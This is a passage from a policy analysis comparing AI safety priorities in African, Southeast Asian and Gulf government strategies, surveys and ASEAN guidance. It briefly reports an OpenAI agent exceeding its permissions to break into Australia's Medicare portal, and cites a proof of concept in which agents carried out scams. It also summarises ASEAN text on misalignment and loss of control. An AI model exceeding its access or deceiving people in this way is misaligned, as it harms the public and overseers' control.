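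| South Africa | Medium | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | (no speeches) | |
| Uganda | (no strategy) | Low | Development Champion |
| African Union | Medium-High | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |

Safety scored lower in speeches than in the strategy in four of the nine countries, and higher only in South Africa. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, where the strategy scored Medium-High and the speeches scored Low. This fits the remark by its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, that Iluobe and Selvan chose as an epigraph: "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

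One explanation is that a strategy can cover many topics, while a speaker has to choose a few. Iluobe and Selvan warn of an "abundance bias" in strategies, which often include goals the state cannot achieve soon. If so, speeches are a better guide than strategies to what leaders care about.

But speeches depend heavily on the occasion. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, commends model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take specified precautions if a model reaches a specified level of capability. He also calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature". This would probably score well for safety on Iluobe and Selvan's scale, but he was introducing a report on AI safety and might choose other words for an audience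 of investors. The African collection has 35 texts from eleven sources, or about three each, so one or two unusual occasions could change a country's score.

The grades also rest on judgement. Iluobe and Selvan do not report how many people graded each document or how often they agreed. A second grader would probably still separate Low from High, but might not separate Medium from Medium-High. Their text also sometimes disagrees with their table of strategies. They group Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus much more on adoption, although they graded its strategy Medium-High. They also place South Africa among the countries that stress governance most, although its strategy scored below those of Ghana and Rwanda. In both cases the text matches the speeches better than the strategies.

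### Which risks count as structural

Iluobe and Selvan found that when African governments do discuss safety, they focus overwhelmingly on "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. A government can deal with many of these through its own laws and by pressuring platforms. The victims are identifiable and often include politicians, since deepfakes tend to target people in office. "Structural" risks, such as concentrated power or misaligned systems, cross borders and are harder to legislate or budget for.

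They drew this distinction themselves, building on earlier work that includes a 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, which separated the effects of AI on power and incentives from accidents and misuse. They present neither kind as more important, and they note that the proximate kind can contribute to the structural kind, for instance when disinformation weakens democratic oversight.

Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that structural risks seemingly get "no attention at all" in existing policy is stronger than their findings, which describe "little attention". Some of their examples also count against it. Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of platforms as governance problems, and these closely resemble technological dependency and concentrated power, two risks they class as structural. They also credit Morocco with emphasising the risks of advanced AI more than any other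 African country. A fairer summary would be that some of these governments worry about dependence on foreign companies, but few say much about losing control of highly capable systems.

The split differs from the one between catastrophic and societal risk. The structural category includes both the weakening of democratic accountability, which a country may be able to reverse, and misaligned systems, whose effects it may not be able to reverse. Neither list of examples includes a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. So the omission of structural risk from a strategy is only a rough guide to how much its drafters thought about catastrophe.

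### Where the 26.8 percent comes from

Segun and colleagues looked for activity as well as words. Only 26.8 percent of the African states measured, they report, showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure means 11 countries out of 41. It comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, lead investigators in South Africa worked with 160 researchers to cover 138 countries and jurisdictions. (IDRC, a Canadian development agency, also funded the paper, and Segun and several co-authors work at the centre that compiles the index.)

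The bar for "concrete activity" was low. The index accepted government frameworks, government actions and initiatives by non-state actors as evidence, and any one of these was enough. A country could therefore be among the 11 because of a university or charity, even if its government had done nothing. Only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence, and part of that evidence was a digital masterplan that calls for a future AI strategy to ensure that systems are safe and secure.

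In other respects the figure is too harsh. The researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed the framework South Africa released for comment and the African Union's strategy, both from 2024. The index also treats safety, accuracy and reliability as one area among 19, and many laws that could restrain a harmful AI system fall outside that area. Segun and colleagues count 36 of 54 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. The percentage also cannot be applied to the whole continent, because the index did not assess 13 of the 54 countries.

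The African Union's strategy lists safety and security standards as the eleventh of its 15 areas for action. Under that heading, it recommends that governments develop flexible rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems", and it proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security and an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The African Union has since appointed the experts. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy but say it includes too few technical measures, such as systems for detecting misinformation. They also want a dedicated African AI safety institute.

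A second edition of the index came out in July 2026, but it does not update the 26.8 percent. According to African Wireless Comms (2026), it covers 135 countries and replaces the 19 areas with five dimensions, including a broader category called Trust and Safety. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5 percent of the index's governance indicators in Africa have no legal framework. That figure covers all of AI governance, so comparing it with the older one would not show a trend. According to Ground News' *Africa*, a digest of press coverage, Nigeria ranks first on the continent and Trust and Safety is its strongest dimension. As a rough check, this agrees with the High grade Iluobe and Selvan gave Nigeria's strategy.

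### The risks that African researchers list

Segun and colleagues sort Africa's risks under the three headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk.

Most of the discussion concerns malicious use: surveillance, election interference, manipulation of public opinion, foreign influence, military use, cybercrime, and abuse of women and girls. In Uganda, police said facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists fear the cameras could be used for other purposes. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile-money scams.

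The malfunction risks are unreliability and bias. Models trained mostly on Western data may fail in African clinics and classrooms, and a diagnostic tool is of little use during a power cut. The systemic risks are lost jobs and environmental harm. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count, and the telecoms company MTN has already moved some call-centre work to a chatbot. The environmental harms include data centres' demand for water in drought-prone countries and discarded electronics that end up in places such as the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra.

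One heading mentions "loss of control", but the cases under it are about war and terrorism. They include the lack of rules for autonomous weapons, counter-terrorism drones that might accidentally harm civilians, armed groups that might hijack military AI, and private contractors that use AI without oversight. None of them involves a general-purpose system that escapes its developer's control. The list doesn't include biological weapons. Some of its examples involve little or no AI, such as the alleged Chinese spying through cameras at the African Union's headquarters, which China denies. Segun and colleagues don't estimate how likely or how large each harm is, so a ministry can't use their list to decide which to address first.

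Segun and colleagues point out that very few African AI strategies and policy guides deal with defence and security, even though several African countries are fighting insurgents who could use open-source AI.

### Counting documents in Southeast Asia

When Chua and colleagues consulted the SEA AI Observatory in July 2025, it listed at least 45 AI policy documents for Singapore, 23 for the Philippines, 18 for Indonesia, 17 for Thailand, 16 for Vietnam and 12 for Malaysia. Two of the three co-authors had helped with the Observatory, which tracks AI policy in Southeast Asia.

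The SEA AI Observatory's *Mapping AI Policies Across Southeast Asia* describes a database of AI policy in general, so these counts do not measure safety. A plan to attract investment can count as much as a rule on testing. Each country's count also includes texts from ASEAN, the regional association, that it shares with its neighbours. A voluntary guide adds as much as a binding law. If a government merged five guides into one statute, its rate of new documents would fall even though its protections had improved.

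The document totals are a poor guide to what each country has done. Malaysia has the fewest documents of the six, yet as ASEAN's chair in 2025 it pushed for a regional AI safety network. Indonesia has 18, but its scheme to improve government data, Satu Data, lost momentum because officials implemented it unevenly. Brunei's working group drafted a guide in three months, which was an efficient use of a small staff, but the guide's principles are similar to ASEAN's and it added few new ideas.

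The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that six of the eight Southeast Asian governments it surveyed had no instrument to support the responsible use of AI in the public sector. The other two had non-binding ones.

Chua and colleagues judge that safety policy in the region "takes a backseat" to plans for the digital economy. Officials have little time, growth comes first, and the economic gains look more certain than the science of safety. The African finding is similar, and the agreement carries some weight because Chua and colleagues used roundtables and desk research instead of graded texts.

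### Gulf strategies

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council are rich, so they offer a partial test of whether poverty explains why governments in the South put safety second. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, studied one national strategy from each member, along with related policies, from 2018 to 2024. They found "soft regulation", meaning that governments rely more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. All six take part in UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI, but none takes part in the Council of Europe's binding treaty. Albous and colleagues see a risk of "ethicswashing", in which governments state ethical principles but don't enforce them.

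So a shortage of money can't fully explain weak safeguards. The Gulf states want AI to reduce their reliance on oil and gas, and they may put that goal ahead of safety, just as poorer countries do with the goal of catching up. The comparison is loose, however, because Albous and colleagues did not grade safety on a scale.

Part of their method was to weight each word by how often it appears in a document and how few of the other documents contain it. In their formula,

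weight = (uses of the word ÷ words in the document) × (number of documents ÷ documents containing the word).

The technique multiplies a word's frequency in a strategy by six if only one of the six governments uses the word, and by one if all six do. If every Gulf government wrote about safety at the same length, "safety" would get a low weight in every strategy. The technique therefore identifies what is distinctive about each strategy, not necessarily what its government cares about most.

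### Is the gap a southern one?

Iluobe and Selvan studied only African texts, and they acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance. Showing that southern strategies neglect safety more than northern ones would require grading the northern ones in the same way.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, a worldwide study by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), covers 74 national strategies, from Canada's and Italy's to Bangladesh's and Jamaica's, and records whether each contains particular goals, approaches and principles. Building national capacity was a goal in 61 strategies and becoming a leader in AI was a goal in 59, but human rights was a goal in only 23. Ethical use was a principle in 68, but fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation and regulation.

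The emphasis on development looks ordinary beside strategies from the Global North. Italy's 2024 strategy stresses industrial competitiveness, and Ireland's echoes the European Commission's ambition for global leadership. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) reviews studies of early national plans, including one of 12 countries, among them the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. It concludes that these plans similarly emphasise the opportunities of AI.

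Enforcement also lags in many places. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the responsible AI index, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that across all 135 countries it compared, laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and tools to enforce them. African countries may be even further behind. They had the lowest average safety score of any region in the index's first edition, and Le360 reports that the continent trails the most advanced economies in the new one.

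Faveri and Bhasin's study can't settle the question about safety itself. They don't separate North from South, and they suggest adding AI safety frameworks to their coding scheme in future, so they did not measure them as a category. They also record each item only as present or absent, so one sentence on ethics scores the same as a chapter. They left out 11 strategies that were not in English, which probably reduces coverage of Latin America more than of South Asia or English-speaking Africa.

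A comparison of AI strategies found that African national strategies match their regional strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic ones match theirs. It suggests that governments with few AI specialists may have used the African Union's text as a template. That could be true of Kenya, whose strategy dates from 2025, but Rwanda published its policy in 2022, two years before the African Union's appeared. Some of the resemblance may have come from the African Union borrowing from its members, or from all of them borrowing from the same foreign documents.

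In *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, Keith (2024) compared the policies of countries in the region with those of members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body whose only Southeast Asian member was Singapore. He found them largely compatible. But compatible policies can still differ greatly in how much attention they give to safety.

A better test would apply Iluobe and Selvan's scheme to a set of European strategies, with at least two people grading each document independently. Italy and Ireland would be better choices than Britain or the United States, which have frontier laboratories and government bodies that test their models. If Italy and Ireland also scored Low on safety, the gap would have less to do with being in the Global South than with buying AI that other countries build.

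## What officials, experts and the public say when asked

The fullest attempt to ask people in Southeast Asia about their priorities is the consultation that AI Safety Asia ran for its report with Brookings (Chua and colleagues). A 2025 survey of 47 countries compares public opinion in emerging economies with that in rich ones. The results of both depend heavily on who answered.

### Six roundtables

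AI Safety Asia held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own. The other three covered Malaysia and Thailand; Brunei, Laos and Vietnam; and Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste. More than 1,000 people took part, nearly all as listeners. Chua and colleagues report "over 30" panellists in their main text and 29 in their method appendix, but their list of speakers has 25 names.

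The organisers found at least one speaker for each of the ten countries then in ASEAN and for Timor-Leste, which was about to join. They looked for people with expertise in AI policy from a mix of government, business, universities and civil society, and preferred locals where possible. A country therefore counted as represented if someone spoke about it, even if its government sent no one. The session that covered Laos had a specialist from the United Nations Development Programme's office there, and the speaker on Myanmar seems to have been a policy lead at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Only about five of the 25 named speakers held posts in Southeast Asian governments or their agencies, so this was more a consultation of experts than of officials.

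The organisers also had a stake in the subject. Five of the named speakers were advisers to AI Safety Asia, and every session had the theme "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", where "X risks" means threats to human existence. DOST-ASTI's announcement of the Manila session, *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia's Perspective* (2024), describes AI Safety Asia's aim as developing the next generation of AI safety talent in Asia. DOST-ASTI, a Philippine state research institute, supported the event and employed one of the three named panellists. These ties don't show that the speakers said what their hosts wanted to hear. But an official who thinks AI safety is irrelevant would probably have declined the invitation, so the sessions can't show how much officials in general care about it.

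After the sessions, Chua and colleagues added desk research and sent each country profile to the panellists for comment. This must have caught errors, but it also gave officials a chance to soften criticism of their own ministries. In the discussions, speakers from civil society mostly analysed government policy and said little about their own organisations' work. Chua and colleagues suspect this bias may have arisen because officials were on the panel.

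### What each country is worried about

Malaysia's government sees AI as a way to catch up and reach high-income status, and the most visible result so far is a boom in data-centre construction. The panellists were more guarded. They raised concerns about the electricity and water that data centres consume, and advised caution towards the foreign companies building them because Malaysia has little experience of governing technology firms.

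In the Philippines, the main concern is job losses. Outsourcing, which includes call centres and back-office work for foreign companies, employs about 1.3 million people and accounts for about 9 percent of the economy. Chua and colleagues also cite an estimate that up to 1.1 million Philippine jobs will disappear, but that study covers the whole labour market and dates from 2018, well before chatbots could do much of a call-centre agent's work. Panellists wanted protection to reach informal and gig workers too. Speakers on Indonesia were also concerned about gig workers, because opaque software could set them unrealistic targets.

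According to the panellists, Vietnam's government treats data protection as a matter of national security and wants above all to stop outsiders from misusing Vietnamese data. They thought the laws were ahead of the public's ability to use them. Vietnam's priority is in tension with Singapore's aim of becoming a trusted hub for data from elsewhere, which depends on its neighbours letting data leave. Singapore wants this role because its own population is too small to supply enough data.

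Timor-Leste has more basic needs. On a United Nations measure that combines health, education and living standards, 48.3 percent of its people are poor, compared with about 4 percent in Indonesia and the Philippines. Panellists said the country should start with digital literacy, laws on privacy and cybersecurity, and trust in institutions. The advice for Laos was similar, with data centres and computing power coming last.

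Panellists called Myanmar "risk-critical" because of its civil conflict and fragile institutions. The country's Safe City project uses cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and critics say the military government uses them to identify dissidents. After the earthquake of March 2025, profiteers spread fabricated videos of the damage to attract clicks. Most advice to poorer countries involves building the state's capacity to manage AI, but in Myanmar that could strengthen government surveillance. The panellists looked to grassroots groups and ASEAN instead.

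Cambodia's panel agreed that a country that buys its AI should focus on the "social risks" and on rules for how people use it. But a former minister at the roundtables warned that a region with no say in the standards could "at best" hope to become a consumer of AI. Cambodia's approach is easier to act on, because its government can set rules for a hospital's chatbot this year, while a seat in a standards body might take many years to bring influence, if it ever does.

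It is hard to tell which of these priorities came from the panels and which from the authors' synthesis, but they are specific enough to cast doubt on a single safety agenda for the region. A programme built around job losses, for example, would suit Manila but do very little for Hanoi or Dili.

### Little data, weak security, few specialists

The obstacles vary less than the priorities. Several governments lack good statistics. Lao, Burmese and Khmer are low-resource languages, so a ministry would struggle to find material for testing an AI assistant in any of them.

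Cybersecurity is also poor in much of the region. In June 2024 an attack on Indonesia's national data centre affected 282 government agencies, and a year later Chua and colleagues reported that only 2 percent of the breached data had been recovered. Myanmar and Timor-Leste have no consolidated data protection law.

Specialists are scarce partly because of pay. At the Philippine session, someone who works in AI safety said that an internship with an American or British non-profit might pay $26 an hour, while a job at a big consulting firm in Manila pays $650 a month, or about $4 an hour. If this one person's comparison is roughly right, foreign safety organisations can easily outbid local employers. That would help the field grow in Manila, but it would also let foreign funders decide what some of the country's best people work on.

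Staff shortages make it harder for governments to consult. Panellists complained that one Philippine consultation had allowed only ten days for comments and that a congressional hearing had dragged on without producing a usable result. They also described a vicious circle in Myanmar, where researchers can't get into well-regarded international forums for political, financial and linguistic reasons, so AI safety gets little attention at home and nobody collects data on it. Without data, nobody can show where the gaps are, and there is little reason to invest in closing them.

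### Scams

Online fraud is the clearest case of a local priority that safety research could serve. Speakers on Singapore described it as "uniquely vulnerable", because it is a financial centre that is moving quickly to digital banking and cashless payment. Much of the fraud comes from within the region. In their commentary for Brookings, Kraprayoon and co-author Shaun Ee cite a United Nations estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in the region's scam centres, many of them victims of trafficking. Another estimate puts Americans' losses to these groups at $3.5 billion in 2023. (Kraprayoon also spoke at the session on Malaysia and Thailand, so this is not an entirely separate source.)

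AI lets a scammer write more persuasive messages, clone voices, fake video and carry on several conversations at once. Safety researchers estimate the "uplift" from such capabilities, meaning how much more harm someone can do with an AI system than without it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that estimates for cyberattacks should reflect how real criminal groups work, including the scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

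A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot that is less persuasive than a human could still increase fraud. Suppose a worker in a scam centre can hold ten conversations at a time, and one target in 100 pays. With a chatbot, the worker can manage 50 conversations, but only one target in 200 pays. The expected number of payments from each batch of conversations rises from 0.1 to 0.25, so the centre takes in two and a half times as much money. A laboratory test comparing single conversations would show that the chatbot was half as effective as the human, but would not measure the increase in total payments.

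Ee and Kraprayoon also want developers to test their safeguards in Southeast Asian languages. They suggest that international standards for "agent identifiers", which signal that the other party is an AI agent, could also help against scams.

Fully automated fraud was still unreliable when Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in February 2025. In one proof of concept, agents carried out a scam from start to finish 36 percent of the time, which the pair considered mediocre. But a gang can run an agent as often as it likes, so even a modest success rate does little to protect victims. The result is also at least 20 months old, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

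Better tests would leave much of the scam industry unaffected. Gangs can use open models with the safeguards removed, and testing does not free trafficked workers or lead the police to raid compounds. But the tests would help a ministry measure a harm its citizens already suffer, and would help researchers who worry about loss of control learn how well AI agents can deceive people and act unsupervised. Where specialists are scarce, using the same work for both purposes partly answers the objection that frontier work takes staff away from present harms.

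### The 70 percent who put societal risk first

AI Safety Asia also asked all attendees, both panellists and listeners, how a government should divide its resources between existential risk and societal risk. Close to 70 percent favoured prioritising societal risk. This is direct evidence of how people in the region rank catastrophic risk, but it needs careful interpretation.

The respondents had chosen to attend an event with "AI Safety" in its title, so they were probably more interested in existential risk than colleagues who didn't attend. A random sample of officials might well have favoured societal risk by a larger margin. However, the respondents included students, researchers and people from industry as well as government staff, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of officials' views.

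People who chose societal risk in the poll could still want more done about catastrophe than anyone in the region does now. Someone who wanted to spend 80 percent of the money on societal risk and 20 percent on existential risk would presumably count among the 70 percent who chose societal risk. Spending a fifth of the budget on existential risk would be a large increase for most of these governments, since Chua and colleagues call frontier and catastrophic risk "a major blind spot" across the region.

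Chua and colleagues rate preparation for frontier AI as both urgent and important. They rate strategies for catastrophic risk as important but less urgent, because many countries need to build basic capacity first. They say the roundtables did not directly discuss their recommendations, so citing the report as proof that Southeast Asian experts are calling for work on frontier risk attributes the authors' view to the panels.

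### Trust in emerging and rich economies

People in emerging economies are more enthusiastic about AI than people in rich ones, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The finding comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*).

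| Share of respondents | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | three in five | two in five |
| Report benefits from AI | 82% | 65% |
| Report AI literacy | 64% | 46% |
| Report AI training | 50% | 32% |

"Emerging" is not another word for the Global South. Economists usually count Poland and Turkey as emerging and Singapore as advanced.

The wording of the questions also matters. Worldwide, 83 percent of respondents believed that AI would bring a wide range of benefits. That is higher than the figure for either group in the table, so the table must measure something else, most likely benefits that people say they have already had. On trust, The New Times reports that 46 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI, while Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that 58 percent viewed it as untrustworthy.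 Those shares add up to 104 percent, so they can't be opposite answers to the same question. If both are right, some people are willing to trust a technology they consider untrustworthy.

The 46 percent is also a doubtful summary of what "people globally" think. If three in five people trust AI in one group and two in five in the other, an average of 46 percent means that the emerging economies supplied only about three tenths of the weight:

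0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46.

Rounding could push emerging economies' share up to about 40 percent, but well over 75 percent of the world's people live in them. If they had 80 percent of the weight, the average would be about 56 percent, and the headline would be that most people are willing to trust AI. This assumes that the emerging countries in the survey are typical of the rest, which is far from certain.

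Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, thinks trust is higher in emerging economies because AI offers people there greater relative benefits and plays a growing part in economic development. This is plausible, since a free chatbot is more useful to someone who can't easily see a doctor or hire a tutor. But part of the gap may come from who answers surveys. Surveys of so many people in so many countries usually rely on online panels, which over-represent urban and more educated people in poorer countries. Figures that Chua and colleagues cite put internet use at about 78 percent in Southeast Asia but only 37 percent in Africa, where an online survey would exclude most people.

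The answers on literacy suggest this is a real problem. In emerging economies, 64 percent of respondents rated themselves as literate in AI, and half reported some training. But the roundtable panellists said that digital literacy was very low in Laos and that grassroots understanding of AI's risks was extremely low in Timor-Leste. The survey may not have covered countries as poor as these, or it may have reached their better-educated residents. People also tend to overrate themselves. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of respondents across all 47 countries said they did not feel they understood AI.

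People in emerging economies may be enthusiastic about AI and still worry about its risks. Worldwide, 83 percent of respondents expected benefits from AI and 70 percent said it needs regulation, so at least 53 percent must have held both views. The overlap in emerging economies alone could be smaller or larger.

The survey also has figures relevant to the worry that people adopt bad systems too readily. Worldwide, 66 percent said they relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. A general question about trust doesn't measure concern about catastrophic risk. Someone may trust a chatbot to help with a job application and still fear that a later system will escape human control, or may never have thought about it.

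## How AI safety entered ASEAN policy

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a guide to AI governance in February 2024. Within two years it had added a second guide, a roadmap to 2030, and an AI Safety Network with a secretariat promised to Kuala Lumpur. No member had a frontier AI laboratory, and most people who attended the region's roundtables put societal risk first, so it is not obvious why the language of AI safety spread so quickly. The documents show fairly well who introduced that language and how much of the original idea survived.

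### How a foreign idea becomes a local one

Political scientists call it norm localisation when local actors reshape a foreign idea to fit their own beliefs and institutions before adopting it. Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) developed the theory from Southeast Asian history. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur had argued that local rulers sought out Indian ideas about kingship to strengthen their own authority, whereas earlier historians had credited conquest or trade with bringing those ideas to the region. The rulers also kept older beliefs, for instance that a king had innate spiritual energy.

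Acharya describes four stages. At first, officials resist the foreign idea because they doubt it is useful or fear it will undermine the way they work. The second stage begins if some of them come to think the idea could make an existing institution more effective or more respected. These "insider proponents" frame the idea in terms that matter locally, and they need enough standing that nobody takes them for agents of a foreign power. In the third stage, they remove the parts that don't fit and add the rest to existing rules or bodies. Finally, new instruments develop from the combination, and the local tradition gains recognition abroad through its link with the foreign idea.

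Suppose a Southeast Asian official admires Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. She might present testing to her colleagues as a way to win consumers' trust in online services. No company in the region makes frontier models, so she would probably drop the testing of unreleased models and keep the advice on testing a finished chatbot. She could then give the work to an existing committee of digital officials, so that no government has to set up a new authority.

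Acharya's own cases are about security in the 1990s. A European idea, "common security", reached Asia under the name "cooperative security", and ASEAN accepted it. Its members began formal security dialogues and formed the core of a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. A second idea, "flexible engagement", would have required ASEAN to relax its rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, and it led to only some weak policy instruments.

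Applied to AI safety, the theory yields four predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

1. A member government or regional body starts the process. A text that outsiders commissioned and wrote would count against this.
2. The sponsors present safety as a help to something ASEAN already wants, such as digital trade.
3. ASEAN drops or postpones whatever clashes with non-interference or seems remote. Binding rules and outside inspection should go, and perhaps loss of control too.
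4. The work goes to existing committees instead of a new authority with its own powers.

Even a good match with Acharya's theory of localisation would be only modest evidence for it. Acharya holds that most contests between foreign and local norms end in localisation, and almost any compromise can be described that way. ASEAN also prefers consensus to binding commitments on most subjects, so anyone who knew the organisation would have predicted a voluntary scheme without the theory.

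### A guide for "traditional" AI

ASEAN (2024) built the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* around seven principles, one of which is "security and safety". The others cover transparency, fairness, human-centricity, privacy, accountability and robustness. The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* calls the guide "business-friendly" and says it covers "traditional AI", meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, as opposed to generative AI, which produces text and images.

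The guide is non-binding soft law. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out that its effect depends on how closely members refer to it in their national strategies. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide on the same day that the European Union approved the technical details of its AI Act, a binding law. ASEAN knew of the European model but chose a much looser one, contrary to the claim in the think-tank paper for Brazil's G20 presidency that developing countries tend to adopt European rules.

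The guide borrowed from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. Like the framework's 2020 edition, it sorts its advice to organisations into four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. The law firm Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance* compares the guide with "the Singapore equivalent".

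In ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), the ministers also agreed to set up a Working Group on AI Governance. *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), dates the group's creation to a retreat in Phnom Penh in March 2024. IMDA regulates digital media and runs much of the country's work on AI testing. By June, according to ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), the group's job included the governance of generative AI and "safe, responsible and ethical use".

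In July 2024, an ASEAN business bulletin reported that Indonesia's communications ministry and Malaysia's MyDIGITAL, a government agency, already saw governments' lack of technical capacity as an obstacle to regional AI governance (ASEAN, 2024). Acharya expects localisation under similar conditions. People are more likely to add to institutions they think are merely inadequate, but may replace ones they think are harmful, as Chinese reformers did with foot binding.

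### Frontier risk "for future consideration"

ASEAN's digital ministers met in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025, where they issued the *2025 Bangkok Digital Declaration* (ASEAN, 2025) and approved extending ASEAN's AI guide to cover generative AI. The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2025) concentrates on six present risks: mistakes that sound convincing, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, private data leaks, and bias. It uses "safety" broadly to mean assessing risks and reducing them to an acceptable level, and it lets developers and deployers decide the details of that level for themselves.

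The extension also has a page headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which covers three concerns. People might use advanced systems to get dangerous information, including about biological weapons. The systems might become independent of human constraint. And agents that improve themselves and work without oversight might pursue goals "in a way that harms human interests", which the guide calls misalignment. An official ASEAN text therefore discusses alignment and loss of control in roughly the terms that safety researchers use.

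ASEAN treats frontier and systemic risks as distant, calling them "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". It also reports a broad consensus that the technology of early 2025 could not escape human constraint. Officials have reason to revisit that judgement after an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in 2026, although an agent that exceeds its permissions is still far from fully independent.

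The paragraph that mentions biological weapons also lists scams, fraud and deepfake pornography as misuse of advanced systems, which looks like local reworking. Placing scams under frontier risk gives a ministry in the region a reason to care about the category. The passages on control and misalignment contain no Southeast Asian example and no suggestion of what either problem would mean for a country that imports its AI. ASEAN seems to have copied these passages more than localised them.

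The eighth of the guide's nine headings for recommendations is "Safety and Alignment Research & Development". The only action under it is for ASEAN to convene researchers to share work and identify regional priorities. Where members have AI safety institutes, ASEAN could help the institutes talk to one another and use them to "plug into international conversations on AI safety". The guide's recommendations are for ASEAN's regional policymakers, not national ones, and members apply them voluntarily.

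Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, finished in May 2024, has the same nine headings in the same order. The word "alignment" therefore reached this part of ASEAN policy through Singapore's framework. A shared outline is much firmer evidence of influence than attendance at a meeting, but it doesn't show who argued for the outline in the working group.

For the Cambodian ministry with the pregnancy chatbot, the guide's section on deployment is more useful than its page on frontier risk. ASEAN advises that testing a model before use is particularly valuable when an organisation has bought it from someone else. It also wants developers to give buyers safety information in a format like a food label. The ministry could require both in its next contract, but the guide does not oblige an American supplier to agree.

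### A roadmap with American funding

The ministers approved the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025-2030)* at the same time. ASEAN (2025) published it with a disclaimer naming USAID, the American aid agency, as the funder. DAI, a development contractor, produced it at USAID's request and takes responsibility for the contents. The tables carry the name of a consultancy, Access Partnership.

The research behind it had similar origins. *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*, by Gonzalez, Kaul and colleagues, describes an 18-month collaboration between USAID, DAI, Access Partnership and the ASEAN Secretariat. Six Access Partnership staff developed the contents, with guidance from USAID and DAI staff. Officials and experts from across the region contributed, and the roadmap attributes its priorities to discussions and workshops with ASEAN stakeholders. Still, a foreign government requested the text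 and foreign contractors produced it, which counts against the prediction of local initiative.

It doesn't follow that Washington used the roadmap to bring in worries about frontier AI. Its eight priorities are:

- training public officials;
- supporting start-ups;
- building digital infrastructure;
- involving communities in decisions about AI;
- creating secure platforms for sharing data;
- holding dialogue on AI governance;
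- collaborating across borders;
- taking part in global forums.

None of the eight deals with dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The roadmap also sets separate actions for three tiers of countries, grouped by how ready they are for AI. Countries in the "emerging" tier should write a national AI strategy, name an agency to run it and enforce data protection. For the "advanced" tier, the risk mitigation actions are stronger cybersecurity and technologies that protect privacy. No action in the roadmap requires a government to test a frontier model. American funding promoted AI adoption and administrative capacity, while the more demanding ideas about safety came through Singapore.

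The roadmap plans for localisation, though it doesn't use the term. It reports that "top-down, normative approaches seldom deliver results in ASEAN" and calls for countries to put responsible AI into practice at their own pace. Acharya similarly expects outsiders to do better when they work through local agents. The roadmap also acknowledges that responsible AI tends to be a lower priority than projects that attract venture capital.

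### From a Malaysian project to a regional network

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made an AI safety network one of its Priority Economic Deliverables, the economic results that a chair hopes to achieve in its year. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), the project had regional endorsement by January 2025. A feasibility study was carried out through MYCentre4IR, a Malaysian policy centre in a World Economic Forum network.

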